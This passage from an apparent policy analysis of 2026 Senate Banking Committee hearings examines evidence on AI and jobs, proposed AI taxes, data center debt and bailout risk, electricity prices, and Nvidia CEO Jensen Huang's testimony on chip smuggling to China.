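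The April figure was more than four times the 2025 average of about 4,600 a month, though a single month may be unusual and the April count also includes other automation. Flynn pointed to new jobs, including tens of thousands building chip factories. But those jobs end when the factories are finished, and a marketing worker who loses a job in Boston can't easily become an electrician in Texas.

Company statements are an unreliable guide to whether AI caused layoffs. Myers West pointed out that employers have reason to blame AI because it makes cost-cutting look like investment in technology. Other employers may avoid mentioning AI for fear of criticism.

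Layoff counts also miss jobs that employers never filled. If employers have responded to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, the fall in young workers' employment that *Canaries* reports could have happened without any company announcing a layoff.

Most of the detailed studies cover a period when AI was much less capable.

| Evidence | Period or technology | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer support rollout (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | An assistant based on GPT-3, a model from 2020 | 14% more issues resolved per hour |
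| Danish pay records (Humlum and Vestergaard) | Chatbots, through December 2024 | No average effect on earnings above 2% |
| *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* | Late 2022 to July 2025 | Employment down 6% for ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations |
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | 2025 | 55,000 announced layoffs attributed to AI |
| Budget Lab at Yale | Published May 2026 | No strong evidence of effects on employment so far |

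The newer evidence covers more capable AI but makes its effects harder to isolate. The difference in capability matters because AI agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In a 2025 experiment that Rinehart cited, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. That result is a reason not to rely on workers' own estimates, but it is no longer a good guide to what AI can do for programmers. The Danish finding on pay could also become outdated.

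### Small businesses and prices

Scott told the committee that small businesses' use of AI, which he put at about 20%, meant that "prices are going to be lower for consumers". He gave no source for the figure, and other estimates are much higher. A US Chamber of Commerce official told a House hearing that 58% of small businesses use generative AI, according to ASBN, a small business news outlet. The estimates probably differ because only some surveys would count an owner who occasionally asks a chatbot to write an email.

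Scott's conclusion also depends on AI reducing a business's costs and on the business passing the savings on. The European Investment Bank paper casts doubt on the first of these. Medium and large companies received most of the productivity gains, and the researchers found no statistically significant effect for micro and small ones. Small companies may still have gained something, since a small effect is hard to detect. Large companies' savings can also fall short of expectations. Myers West cited a June 2026 survey by the consulting firm Bain in which nearly 40% of companies said AI had cut their costs by significantly less than they expected.

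Even if small businesses did gain, prices would not fall by much. For example, if AI made the staff 4% more productive at a bakery that spends 40% of its budget on wages, the bakery would save at most 1.6% of its costs, or about five cents on a $3 loaf, before paying for the software. If only one bakery in five had AI, those bakeries could also leave prices unchanged and keep the savings. Competition would force prices down only once most bakeries had the same advantage.

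AI may help consumers more by making it easier to start a business. Rinehart said startups can now use it to write code and marketing copy, design prototypes and automate office work at a fraction of the old cost, and that this has led to a boom in new companies. New competitors can push prices down even if existing small businesses become no more productive. Scott's prediction could therefore still come true, but the share of small businesses using AI is not evidence for it.

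### Warren's proposal to tax AI

Two weeks before the hearing, Warren proposed an excise tax on AI data centers' energy use in *Warren for TIME* (2026), an op-ed that her office republished. Larger centers would pay more. She also wanted a wealth tax, higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, and a stronger minimum tax on the largest companies. The money would help pay for universal health care, unemployment insurance, free education, apprenticeships and a jobs guarantee.

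Warren's best argument is that the tax system favors machines over people. An employer pays a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, or $6,120 on a salary of $80,000, but pays no such tax on software that does the same work. She also objected to tax breaks for buying equipment, but that complaint is weaker, because letting companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately only treats equipment the way wages are already treated.

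An energy tax would correct the imbalance only roughly, since a data center uses the same electricity whether its customers are replacing workers or helping them. A low rate would also raise little money. Warren did not name a rate, but if AI data centers used 250 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $2.5 billion. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of universal health care and a jobs guarantee, so most of the money would have to come from her taxes on wealth and corporations.

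Mike Rounds told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow its development or move it abroad. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would hardly do either. An Nvidia B300 that draws two kilowatts, including its share of cooling, uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so the tax would add $175 a year to the cost of running a chip that sells for about $40,000. His objection would be stronger against a rate high enough to pay for Warren's programs.

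Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a center-right research group, made a different objection. He told Roll Call that the worst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized", and favored tax reforms that would make sense whether or not those predictions come true. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called the idea of taxing AI companies "not bad".

The Banking Committee cannot advance the proposal because the Finance Committee handles taxes. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the Finance Committee's senior Democrat, proposed an excise tax on data centers in August (Becker, 2026, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*). In October he added proposals on wage security, which the Finance Committee published. His staff had earlier described a program for employees who lose their jobs to AI.

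By then there were several competing ideas:

- A bill described by Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, would tax the units of text that AI models process and use the money for jobs in areas such as construction and child care if AI caused mass unemployment.
- Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill in September to create a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, as his office announced in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).
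- Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, listed options that range from data center property taxes to public ownership of AI companies.

A tax on tokens would track AI use more closely than a tax on electricity would. But Rinehart noted that the cost of producing each answer has been falling quickly, so a fixed tax per token would become a growing share of the price.

Warren has also scrutinized existing tax breaks. In September, Senate Democrats asked Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft how much the 2025 Republican tax law had reduced their taxes on AI spending, according to *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Almazora, 2026).

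### Training, better data and the workforce bills

Scott, Warren and Flynn all wanted more training. Flynn asked for federal money for science, technology and computer education, and pointed to partnerships between AI companies and community colleges. There is some evidence that training makes AI more useful at work. According to Rinehart, European Investment Bank researchers found that an extra percentage point of spending on training raised productivity by 5.9% at companies using AI, compared with 2.4% for the same increase in software spending.

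How people use AI can also affect how much they learn. Rinehart described an experiment in which high school students did better at mathematics with GPT-4, then did 17% worse than other students once they lost access to it. Students who used a version designed as a tutor largely avoided this drop. An employer that lets beginners hand all their work to AI could have a similar problem.

Courses will not help much if employers have stopped hiring even well-trained beginners. Apprenticeships, which Warren wants to fund, fit that problem better because they come with a job and give beginners the experience other employers ask for.

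Rinehart asked Congress for scenario planning and better data. In one scenario AI spreads slowly and mostly helps workers, while in another it puts sharp pressure on entry-level jobs. Congress would decide in advance which signs to watch for and what to do in each case. It could agree, for instance, to pay for apprenticeships if employment of recent graduates in occupations exposed to AI fell by a certain amount. Such planning would suit both Warren, who does not want to wait for mass layoffs, and those who doubt they will happen.

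Such a plan depends on data the government does not yet collect. Rinehart said American statistics show whether a person has a job, but often not whether AI has changed the work. He wanted the government to link university records, state workforce data and job postings. A similar link in Denmark, between survey answers and pay records, let Humlum and Vestergaard check whether employers using AI had hired fewer young people. American researchers have mostly had to guess at AI use from a person's occupation.

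Flynn asked Congress to pass three bills: the AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S. 3339), the Workforce Transparency Act (S. 4476) and the Economy of the Future Commission Act (S. 4046 in the Senate and H.R. 8345 in the House). He said they would help policymakers understand AI's effects on workers and recommend how to prepare for them. These are modest requests from an industry that may face new taxes, but the bills would help answer the question that divided the witnesses. All three were still pending when Flynn testified, and Roll Call reported later that month that AI proposals in Congress were not gaining much momentum.

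## Debt, electricity bills and the question of a bailout

Technology companies used to pay for data centers mostly out of their own revenue, but they now also borrow heavily. Warren and Myers West told the committee that, because of this debt, a downturn in AI could hurt banks, pension funds and families who had never invested in an AI company. AI companies' revenue has grown fast since June, which makes a collapse soon less likely. But the two largest developers still lose money, and they have promised to spend many times their annual revenue.

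### How a downturn could spread

Myers West wrote in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $131 billion on data centers in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the full year. The bank Morgan Stanley projected that large technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. They have to raise the rest, and the bank expected AI debt issued in 2026 to top $500 billion.

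Myers West compared this forecast with the $121 billion that large technology companies borrowed in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the increase because the forecast covers AI debt worldwide, including debt taken on by other borrowers.

Some of the debt never appears on the balance sheet of the technology company that will use the data center. The technology company and its investors create a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own one project. The vehicle borrows the money, builds the data center and rents it to the technology company, which owes rent instead of loan repayments.

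Myers West's example was Meta's Hyperion data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture in which it owns 20% and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80%. The buildings and their power and cooling equipment will cost about $27 billion, part of which the venture borrows by selling bonds. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend. If Meta leaves, the venture still owes its bondholders, and few other companies need a data center of that size in rural Louisiana.

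Meta has kept some of the risk by promising the venture a limited payment if Meta leaves early and the campus has lost too much value. Meta described the deal in a press release, but investors have difficulty adding up many such deals, which companies may treat differently in their accounts. An accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in May that companies must weigh several factors to decide whether to report these structures in their financial statements, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026).

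The next link is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. Warren told the hearing that these funds borrow from banks, so their losses could bring down giant banks. Suppose a fund lends $100 million to data centers, using $60 million from its investors and $40 million from a bank. If the loans lose a quarter of their value, the investors lose $25 million and the bank can still recover everything. The bank loses money only if the loans lose more than 60% of their value. Large banks would therefore suffer direct losses only in a very deep slump, or if the funds had borrowed a much larger share of the money they lent.

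A more likely danger is that the funds stop lending. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in May that a withdrawal of private credit could spread trouble through the financial system. Companies with no connection to AI might then be unable to renew their loans, which is roughly the "credit freeze" that Myers West described to Warren. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, also warned in May that private credit is opaque and often goes to weaker, more indebted borrowers, a description that fits small cloud companies better than Meta.

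The funds' investors include pension plans, life insurers and workplace retirement accounts. New York's and Pennsylvania's state pension plans have money in a $7 billion Blue Owl infrastructure fund that, according to Myers West, helped finance Meta's Louisiana project. Public employees' savings are therefore exposed, though not necessarily in danger. New York's state pension fund holds more than $250 billion, so it would lose less than 3% of its assets even if it had supplied all $7 billion and the Blue Owl fund became worthless.

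Shares are a much larger exposure. About 60% of Americans own stock, and seven technology companies make up roughly a third of the market. People spend less when they feel poorer, and Myers West estimated that a $1 trillion fall in share prices would reduce consumer spending by about $35 billion. That is less than 0.2% of what American consumers spend in a year, though she called it a significant shock. If the relationship held for a $20 trillion loss, spending would fall by $700 billion, or about 3%, enough to cause a recession.

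The $20 trillion figure comes from *After the AI Crash*, a March 2026 report by Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. It is an estimate of how much household wealth a crash could destroy, and doesn't mean that a crash is likely. Myers West noted that this would be $3 trillion more than households lost in the 2008 financial crisis. But American households now own more than $170 trillion, so they would lose about 12% of their wealth, compared with about a quarter in 2008.

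| Amount | What it measures | Forecast or reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $131 billion | Data center spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, first quarter of 2026 | Reported |
| $700 billion | The same four companies' spending in all of 2026 | Forecast by the companies |
| $121 billion | New debt of large technology companies in 2025 | Reported |
| Over $500 billion | AI debt issued worldwide in 2026 | Forecast by Morgan Stanley |
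| Nearly $3 trillion | Large technology companies' spending through 2028 | Forecast by Morgan Stanley |
| Over $20 trillion | Household wealth lost in an AI crash | Estimate for an event that may not happen |

Contracts between AI companies could make a downturn spread faster. According to Myers West, OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Nvidia agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which uses Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI could not pay, its suppliers would lose revenue at once, and some of them have borrowed to build what OpenAI ordered.

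Warren has compared the AI boom to 2008 for months, and in an April speech she called the parallels "striking" (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event Highlighting Economic and Financial Risks*, 2026). Another possible precedent is the bursting of the technology bubble in 2000, when shareholders bore most of the losses and the banking system survived, although the country did not regain the lost jobs until 2005. Which precedent fits better depends on how much of the AI boom is financed by debt and who holds that debt, and the public figures are not enough to settle that.

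### Warren's figure of $7 trillion

Warren told the witnesses that AI companies were "on track" to spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, used the same number for investment in all data centers worldwide, with 40% of it in the United States. He cited McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, which projects that data centers will need $6.7 trillion by 2030 to keep up with demand, including $5.2 trillion for AI.

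Warren's version therefore rounds up a world total and includes about $1.5 trillion for ordinary computing. It also presents a projection of the spending needed to meet demand as spending already planned. AI companies would not necessarily pay for all of it, because the total includes power plants and transmission lines, according to MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025). If AI's share of the spending is the same in the United States as elsewhere, AI spending there would be about $2.1 trillion.

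The projection dates from April 2025 and may now be too low. If Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft repeated their 2026 spending every year through 2030, they alone would spend $3.5 trillion.

Lenders' risk depends as much on what the money buys as on the total. About 60% of the investment goes to chipmakers and other technology suppliers, 25% to energy and cooling and 15% to construction, according to OODA Loop's *The Great Compute Buildout*. McKinsey assumed that companies will replace their AI chips every four years. A building can secure a 20-year loan, but a chip loses most of its value long before such a loan is repaid. A lender who seizes a failed data center in its fifth year may find its most expensive equipment obsolete.

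### Whether the demand is real

Rinehart rejected what he called a "folk theory" that the data center boom is fake. In the appendix to his testimony, he described a market for compute that grows with the number of tokens models process. Each question to a chatbot uses chip time, memory and power. The cost of an answer has been falling, but people are asking for so many more that total demand for compute keeps rising.

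He also had an innocent explanation for deals that look suspicious to Myers West. AI developers can own their data centers for control or rent them from specialists for flexibility, and most do some of both through long contracts and partnerships. Some idle capacity isn't necessarily a sign of overbuilding either, because developers need it to answer users within seconds at the busiest hour.

This account explains why companies build, but it doesn't guarantee that lenders will be repaid. Rinehart himself warned that if businesses are slow to find good uses for AI, companies will build compute before there is enough valuable work for it. He also pointed out that AI differs from ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer. An AI company pays for chip time and power with every answer, so as its revenue grows, it makes a profit only if customers pay enough above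 that cost to cover the cost of developing its models.

Demand for AI can be real and still disappoint. Uber, for example, used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its chief operating officer then said the cost was getting harder to justify, according to Myers West. She also said that customers are paying subsidized prices. If so, some would use less AI at a price that covered its cost. In a Bain survey she cited, 44% of companies were funding their next round of AI spending with savings from earlier rounds, but those savings had consistently fallen short of expectations.

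Revenue since the hearing supports Rinehart's case and shows that the AI industry has real customers. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its quarterly revenue growth slowed to about 47%, from 144% the quarter before. OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

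The same results show why lenders should still be careful. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter. Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes and is a poor measure of how the business is doing. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, and it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

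Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to spend far more than their annual revenue. Anthropic has about $895 billion of future spending commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave total $610 billion, or 12 years of its current revenue. Both companies are counting on several more years of rapid growth. They may be right, but slower growth could leave them unable to pay even if their products remained popular. Telecommunications companies went bankrupt in the early 2000s after laying fiber-optic cable that people later used.

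### The AI Bubble Transparency Act

Warren and Blumenthal introduced the AI Bubble Transparency Act to find out who would bear such losses. The bill covers banks, insurers, private credit funds and other financial companies, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026). In January, Warren led senators in asking Bessent, who chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, to open an inquiry into AI debt. The Treasury did not confirm that it would.

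The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Bubble Transparency Act* sets out three steps:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Office of Financial Research, a part of the Treasury, orders financial companies to report their loans to AI companies and their stakes in them. The reports must give each loan's size, interest rate, length and collateral, and the borrower's total debt, including debt held off its balance sheet.
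2. Within a year, the office gives the unedited data to the leaders of the Senate and House committees that oversee finance.
3. By the same deadline, the Financial Stability Oversight Council publishes a report on how a sharp fall in AI investments could threaten the financial system, and recommends what regulators and Congress should do.

The office may exempt banks with less than $10 billion in assets and financial companies with less than $500 million at stake. The office can already compel companies to hand over such data, so the bill's main effect would be to require the Treasury to ask for it.

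The report would also have to cover indirect exposure, such as a bank's loan to a fund that lends to data centers. This is the step in Warren's argument with the least public evidence. But if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the public report would not be due until January 2028. By then, technology companies would have spent most of the $3 trillion that Morgan Stanley forecast.

The Senate referred the bill, S. 4743, to the Banking Committee on June 10. The committee does not appear to have acted on it by early December.

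A second bill, the AUDIT AI Act, may have better prospects. Democrats Mark Warner and Angela Alsobrooks and Republicans John Kennedy and Mike Rounds introduced it on November 19. All four sit on the Banking Committee (Faisal, *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals*, 2026). The bill would give the SEC 180 days to write disclosure rules. Public companies outside finance would have to identify their AI joint ventures, leases and guarantees, according to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026).

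In the Louisiana case, Warren's bill would make Blue Owl report its stake to the government, while the AUDIT AI Act would make Meta tell its shareholders about the venture and the guarantee. The Senate Banking Committee has 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats, so the AUDIT AI Act would have a majority if its two Republican sponsors and every Democrat voted for it. Scott would still have to schedule the vote. The committee's published text of his opening remarks in June does not mention AI debt.

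### The bailout question

Toward the end of her time, Warren asked each witness for a one-sentence answer on whether they would support the Trump administration bailing out AI companies and "Big Tech CEOs". The Senate Banking Committee's transcript records the replies:

- Myers West said she would not support a bailout.
- Rinehart said "Goodness no".
- Feith said it was "hard to generalize" and that the Commerce Department could make good use of money left from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. When Warren pressed him, he said that bringing chipmaking to the United States was a better bet.
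- Flynn agreed with Feith, said he had not seen any particular proposal and offered to take the question back.

Warren accused the panel of trying to "backpedal". The accusation was fair in the case of Flynn, who never said no to a bailout and whose members could receive the money. Feith did not defend a bailout either, but he answered a different question, about paying companies to build factories. Rinehart's reply is the most politically interesting, because a free-market economist gave the same answer as one of the industry's harshest critics.

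In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, called for a government "backstop", a guarantee under which taxpayers would cover some losses on AI investments. Altman distanced himself from the idea after an outcry. Warren told the hearing that OpenAI had also asked the administration for wider tax incentives and loan guarantees.

Myers West's examples of the bailout she sees already under way include:

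- a $1 billion federal loan to restart a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft's data centers;
- $1 billion for AI in the 2025 Republican tax and spending law;
- federal land for data centers;
- partnerships that let companies use data held by national laboratories;
- government help in selling American AI systems abroad.

A bailout usually means rescuing a company that would otherwise fail. Microsoft does not need rescuing, and a loan repaid with interest may cost taxpayers nothing. Supporters would call these measures industrial policy, meaning public help for an industry the government wants to grow. Flynn asked for more of it at the hearing, including an extension of a tax credit for chip factories that companies can claim only if they start building by the end of 2026. The sums Myers West gave are also small, totaling $2 billion, or about 0.3% of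 what four companies expected to spend this year.

Her wider definition makes most sense for guarantees. The government pays nothing when it signs a guarantee, and pays later only if the borrower defaults. By guaranteeing a data center's debt, it therefore agrees in advance to rescue the lenders. Friar's backstop would have worked this way, but a lease of federal land would not.

House Democrats have since used the narrower meaning of "bailout". A resolution in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) says that Congress must refuse extra money or exceptional regulatory support to companies facing collapse because of trouble in the AI market, and must help the people harmed instead. Greg Casar and Maxine Waters led it on October 29, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). The resolution expresses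 an opinion and would not bind a future Congress. It also leaves out most of the help Myers West objects to, because the companies that received that help were healthy at the time.

Meanwhile, Trump's advisers were debating whether the government should take shares in AI companies, according to Legis1. Shares would give taxpayers part of any profit, which a grant or a guarantee usually does not. They would also give the government a financial reason to keep those companies in business.

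### Electricity bills

Warren said that residential electricity prices had risen more than 16% since Trump took office and could rise as much as 40% more by 2030. She gave no source for either figure. The 16% figure covers price increases nationwide, whatever their cause. It probably exaggerates the trend, because Trump took office in January and prices are usually lowest in winter. The 40% figure is the top of a forecast range. If both figures proved right, a household that paid $150 a month in January 2025 would pay about $244 in 2030 for the same amount of power.

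Myers West said that wholesale electricity prices near data centers had risen by as much as 267% in five years, a figure that describes the worst-affected places. Household bills rose much less, because households pay a retail rate that also covers power lines, repairs and the utility's other costs.

Data centers can raise or lower electricity bills. A utility has large fixed costs, such as power lines, and a big new customer can cover part of them. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle, found this effect between 2019 and 2024. States where demand grew fastest tended to have smaller price increases. Prices rose mainly because of storms, wildfires, natural gas costs and the replacement of old equipment.

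Data centers can raise electricity bills across a whole region when it runs short of power plants. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions that pay plants to be available in a future year. When expected demand approaches supply, the price paid to every plant jumps, and customers far from any data center pay more. In January 2026, PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion of the cost of three annual auctions, nearly half the total, to existing and expected data centers. That is about $115 per person per year, though businesses pay part of it.

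These findings are compatible because most states had spare capacity through 2024, while the PJM auctions reflect a shortage that data centers helped cause. Warren was therefore right about families in PJM's region, but the national rise of 16% is a poor measure of how data centers have affected them.

The companies' March 2026 pledge to the White House does not fully solve this problem. A company can pay for its own power lines and still raise the auction price for everyone, unless it also adds enough new generation to supply its data center. The pledge is voluntary, and the state regulators who decide how utilities divide most costs among customers are not part of it. A state can require large data centers to sign long contracts and to pay for equipment built for them even if they close early. Such a rule protects households better than the pledge does, but only in that state.

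Flynn asked for grid funding and faster permits to increase the supply of electricity. He also backed three bills on transmission and efficient cooling, and argued that permitting delays raise costs for consumers as well as businesses. More power plants would lower the price at auctions like PJM's, but they take years to build, and faster permits do not determine who pays for the new transmission lines.

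Congress had not settled the issue by December. The House passed a bill to limit what data centers cost other electricity customers, but in September Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, blocked a Senate attempt to pass it without a recorded vote. Heinrich considered the bill too weak, according to International Business Times' *The House Passed a Bill To Curb The Cost Of AI Data* (2026). In October Warren co-authored a Senate report that accused large technology companies of misleading the public about the costs and benefits of their data centers (Popli, *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech’s Case for AI Data Centers*, 2026).

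## Nvidia's chief executive before the committee in December 2026

Jensen Huang refused to testify at the June hearing. On December 3 he testified before the committee as the only witness and said that smugglers were sending computers with Nvidia's chips to China. He still maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. By then, a scandal involving one of Nvidia's customers had made Republicans on the committee as eager to question him as Warren had been.

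### Why Warren wanted Huang under oath

Warren wrote to Huang on June 4, inviting him to testify about export controls and Nvidia's business in China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Huang replied that he was "unable to attend", according to the news site Domino Theory, and offered Warren a tour of Nvidia's headquarters. Warren's staff then asked Nvidia for other dates when Huang could speak in public (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify*, 2026).

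At the June hearing, Warren said she wanted Huang to repeat under oath his claims that there was no evidence of anyone diverting Nvidia's chips and that China's military did not want them. She countered by citing a New York Times report that nearly every branch of the Chinese military had sought the chips, and federal charges over diverted chips and servers worth billions of dollars, according to the Senate Banking Committee's transcript.

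A witness under oath who knowingly makes a false statement about something important commits perjury, while an executive who says the same thing in an interview risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit from investors. Huang's first claim was already hard to defend in June, because prosecutors had published their account of the Super Micro scheme in March. But Warren did not say when Huang had made the claim.

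### What changed between June and December

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the second-largest entry in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases. The company denies the allegations against it.

Huang stepped down on November 12 and returned on November 23, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that the board voted unanimously to bring him back and said that information from the US government had left it confident he posed no national security risk. Investors responded by pushing Nvidia's shares up 31.5% in a day, according to CNA's *Jensen Huang’s stunning return as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

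President Trump had intervened on Huang's behalf. Mollman and Feldman reported that Huang told the committee Trump called him twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials give the board assurances about his return. Nvidia's independent investigation was still under way when the board reinstated him, according to *GOP senator set to grill Nvidia CEO* (Mollman, 2026). The board therefore relied on an administration that wanted Huang back, without waiting for its own investigators' findings.

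The Justice Department had also opened a criminal investigation into possible export control violations involving Megaspeed, and the Commerce Department had blacklisted seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, three of them with Megaspeed in their names. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, which is consistent with the investigation because a customer can break the law without its supplier's knowledge.

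Republicans were not reassured, and Pete Ricketts said on Fox News on November 29 that Huang had "no credibility" and that Nvidia should have fired him. This contradicted Trump, who had presented Huang as effectively exonerated.

### The House interview and the rewritten statement

On December 1, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China questioned Huang behind closed doors for about 12 hours. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang's most frequent answers were "I do not recall" and "I don't know", and accused him of "willful blindness" to security risks. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

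According to lawmakers, Huang also acknowledged that he had left his phones and computers with Alice Huang. He told them he had no sign that anyone had taken anything from the devices or tampered with them.

The committees questioned Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, the next day. Mast said afterward that the two men's accounts did not match and that he believed Teter more. The interviews were private, so outsiders have only the lawmakers' descriptions.

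Huang changed his opening statement between the two hearings, and both versions are public. Hanson (2026) compared them in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*.

| Subject | To the House, December 1 | To the Senate, December 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Megaspeed | It "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge" | Huang "did not believe" it was diverting chips |
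| Nvidia's past conduct | He believed it had complied with all applicable export control and security laws | No such assurance |
| Smuggling | No statement that Nvidia needed help to stop it | "No company alone can stop smuggling" |
| Limits on sales to China | They could give rivals such as Huawei a protected home market | No such warning |
| Alice Huang | He did not believe he had ever given her sensitive information | He "never" gave her any |

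If investigators prove that Megaspeed diverted chips, the first sentence about the company will have been wrong, but the second could still be true because it is only about what Huang thought. His statement about Alice Huang became riskier for him, because a single message containing confidential information would contradict it.

### What Huang conceded and what he maintained

The Senate Banking Committee's official notice of the December hearing, "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of U.S. Export Controls", lists Huang as the only witness. The questioning lasted more than three hours.

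Scott asked Huang whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. Huang answered that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" and described a long supply chain with several places where chips can leak out, according to the newsletter transcript *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to companies that build computers, and those companies sell the computers to data centers and cloud providers. Huang said the diversion happens further down the chain.

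In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or planning to. That claim covers only Nvidia's own customers, although a smuggler can buy from a computer maker. It also covers only what Nvidia believed, so it would be true even if a customer had completely fooled the company.

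American export rules treat a company as knowing something if it was aware of a high probability that it was true, and deliberately avoiding the facts can count as evidence of that awareness. Mast's phrase "willful blindness" therefore describes conduct that could matter in court. The legal question for Nvidia would be how much its staff had been told about Megaspeed and whether they had checked.

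Arizona Democrat Ruben Gallego came close to this question. He told Huang that Nvidia had eventually put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list. Huang replied that this was "not because of ownership" and that he remembered Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner, according to the Decoding Fox News transcript of the third hour. If Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed for another reason, that reason would help show whether anyone at Nvidia had suspected diversion.

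Cutting off Megaspeed may not have achieved much either. *Jensen Huang Said “I Don’t Recall” for 12 Hours* (Coleman, 2026), a personal newsletter, relays a Bloomberg report on Malaysian trade records, which reportedly show that Megaspeed brought in at least 17,544 GB300s, a Blackwell product, worth about $787 million in November 2025. Nvidia says it had stopped supplying the company by then. If both are right, Megaspeed could still get Nvidia's best chips from someone else, which fits Huang's account of the supply chain but makes Nvidia's checks look weak.

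Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out Nvidia chips, possibly to users linked to China's military. Huang said that those users are "not my customers" and that identifying them is a real problem. His main remedy was Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's tracking software, though he acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept it. He also pointed to a new chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security.

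In the statements Warren quoted in June, Huang had said there was no evidence of smuggling. By December, he said that it was happening and that Nvidia needed the government's help to stop it. The change in his position on China's interest in the chips is less clear. In his written testimony, he said that China "along with every other global power" wants the most sophisticated AI chips, but he did not mention the Chinese military.

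After the hearing, Nvidia defended him in a statement to CNBC, which Mollman and Feldman quote, saying he had "made clear NVIDIA's compliance with export control laws". The statement is firmer than his written testimony, from which he had removed the assurance about past compliance.

### The exchanges with Scott, Warren, Britt and Ricketts

Scott's tone was very different from June, when he argued that export rules should let American companies compete abroad and avoided Warren's question about a markup. In December he said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). He asked whether the country could trust companies like Nvidia without "perpetual oversight", and said he hoped Huang would support the export control bills.

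Scott also demanded that Nvidia preserve all documents, records and correspondence related to the matter. The demand could prove more important than anything Huang said that day, because his defense depends on what he and Nvidia believed at the time, and old emails and sales records are better evidence of that than his memory.

Warren opened by saying that the main questions were how Huang had spent years putting national security at risk for profit and why the government had let him, not his affair. She accused him of lying about smuggling, the Chinese military's access to his chips, and the affair. She also said he had claimed to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips. Epoch reported that Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites was about 50,000 short of what Megaspeed had imported.

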